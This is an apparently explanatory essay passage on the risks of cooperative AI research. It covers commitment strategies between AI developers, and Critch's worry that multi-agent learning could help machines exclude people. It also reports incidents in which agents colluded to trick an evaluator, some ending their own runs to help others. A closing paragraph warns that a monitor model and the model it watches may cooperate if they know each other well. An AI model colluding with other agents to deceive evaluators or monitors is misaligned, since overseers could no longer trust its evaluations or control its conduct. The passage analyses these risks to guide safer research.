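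The ability to commit, which let the boards make a fair agreement, also lets the first board to commit take nearly all the benefit. For example, A's board could submit a program that keeps review only if B's program keeps review and gives A's board 0.9 points. B's board gets 2.1 points if it accepts and at most 2 if it refuses, so it accepts, and A's board gets 3.9.

This is partly why Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for helpfulness. He thought it would most likely be used to help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might gradually replace people by becoming much better than them at cooperating. The projects he considered most promising get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since that could prevent conflicts in which humanity is a bystander. He warned that even these projects could help machines exclude people.

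There are signs that AI agents already collude without help from this research. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for the others, although they gained nothing themselves. If agents can do this anyway, avoiding the subject won't prevent collusion, and researchers need to understand it to stop it. But this doesn't justify every project. A method for detecting secret cooperation is easier to defend than one for speeding up cooperation between machines.

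Researchers in the field mostly try to choose work that helps safety more than it helps misuse. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* advises them to consider the risk of misuse whenever they choose a topic or decide whether to publish, and to consult colleagues who work on safety, because publication is often irreversible. It acknowledges that such judgements are difficult, since people might not have predicted the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. The advice is sensible but relies on researchers judging their own projects. As a more specific safeguard, Critch and Krueger suggest favouring methods of cooperation that would still work if one participant were human.

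It may also be possible to control what agents know about each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs cooperated more as they learned more about their opponents. Two companies that want to keep a safety agreement would benefit from this cooperation, so their agents should be as transparent to each other as possible. A developer who uses one model to monitor another does not want the two to cooperate, so they should know as little as possible about each other. This is difficult if they are copies of the same model, since each can predict a good deal about the other by considering what it would do itself.
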